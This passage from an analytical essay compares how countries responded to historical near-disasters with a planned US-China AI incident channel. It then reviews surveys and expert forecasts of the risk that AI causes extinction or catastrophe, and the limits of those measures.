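| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | A treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within five months | Little |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Closer cooperation against terrorist financing | Bulk collection of phone records and the invasion of Iraq |

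The Cuban missile crisis had both effects. It frightened the superpowers enough that they wanted a direct line, but it also convinced Soviet leaders that they needed more missiles. The six cases suggest that rivals can agree quickly after a near miss when they have to give up little, though six well-known cases can't establish how often each result occurs. The planned American and Chinese channel for AI incidents closely resembles the Chernobyl treaty, because both require a state to warn others about an accident but not to give up the technology that caused it.

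Deeper change came only after the Second World War, which killed more than 60 million people and left victors strong enough to set the terms. They occupied Germany and gave themselves vetoes in the UN Security Council. If AI politics follows that pattern, a near miss will produce hotlines, while deeper change will require a catastrophe or a dominant power. Supporters of an AI-enforced settlement hope to avoid needing either by making an agreement between equals trustworthy, but nobody has built a system that can enforce one. Even a catastrophe might not lead to a new settlement, because a nuclear war might leave no victor able to rebuild anything.

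### What surveys can measure

Surveys show how worried people are about AI, though few cover these five outcomes separately. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest round, which was conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

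*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 wording of the main question, which asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

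It is unclear how these answers relate to the outcomes above. A nuclear war that killed a billion people wouldn't count, because humanity would survive and might recover. A permanent dictatorship might count, depending on whether the respondent thinks humanity has lost its power when one human still rules. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

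Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. The same researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50%.

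The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels that include superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the median expert in one of the institute's tournaments in 2022 put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion didn't bring the two groups to agreement. In spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports Bloomberg's interpretation of the institute's work, that AI probably won't kill everyone but the odds remain worryingly high.

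IDM also describes a June 2026 study by MIT FutureTech that addresses the outcomes above more directly. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk from the centralisation of power both stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions.

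These figures sound more alarming than the forecasts of extinction partly because the study counts much smaller disasters. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005.

The public is more pessimistic than most experts. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This is the share of people who are worried, not their estimate of the probability, and "somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This gives little support to Korten's hope that visible danger will change behaviour,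 since many people evidently fear AI and keep using it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk. The two polls used different wording, so it is hard to tell whether fear has grown.

Well-informed individuals disagree just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of an AI disaster from below 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though the estimates don't all refer to the same kind of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading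 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and its effects on society. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

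Experts who forecast a unique disaster can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do, by checking each forecast the next day. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and another at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The chance of getting through the next ten years safely is then 99% by the first estimate and 99.9% by the second, so a safe decade would barely help anyone decide between them.
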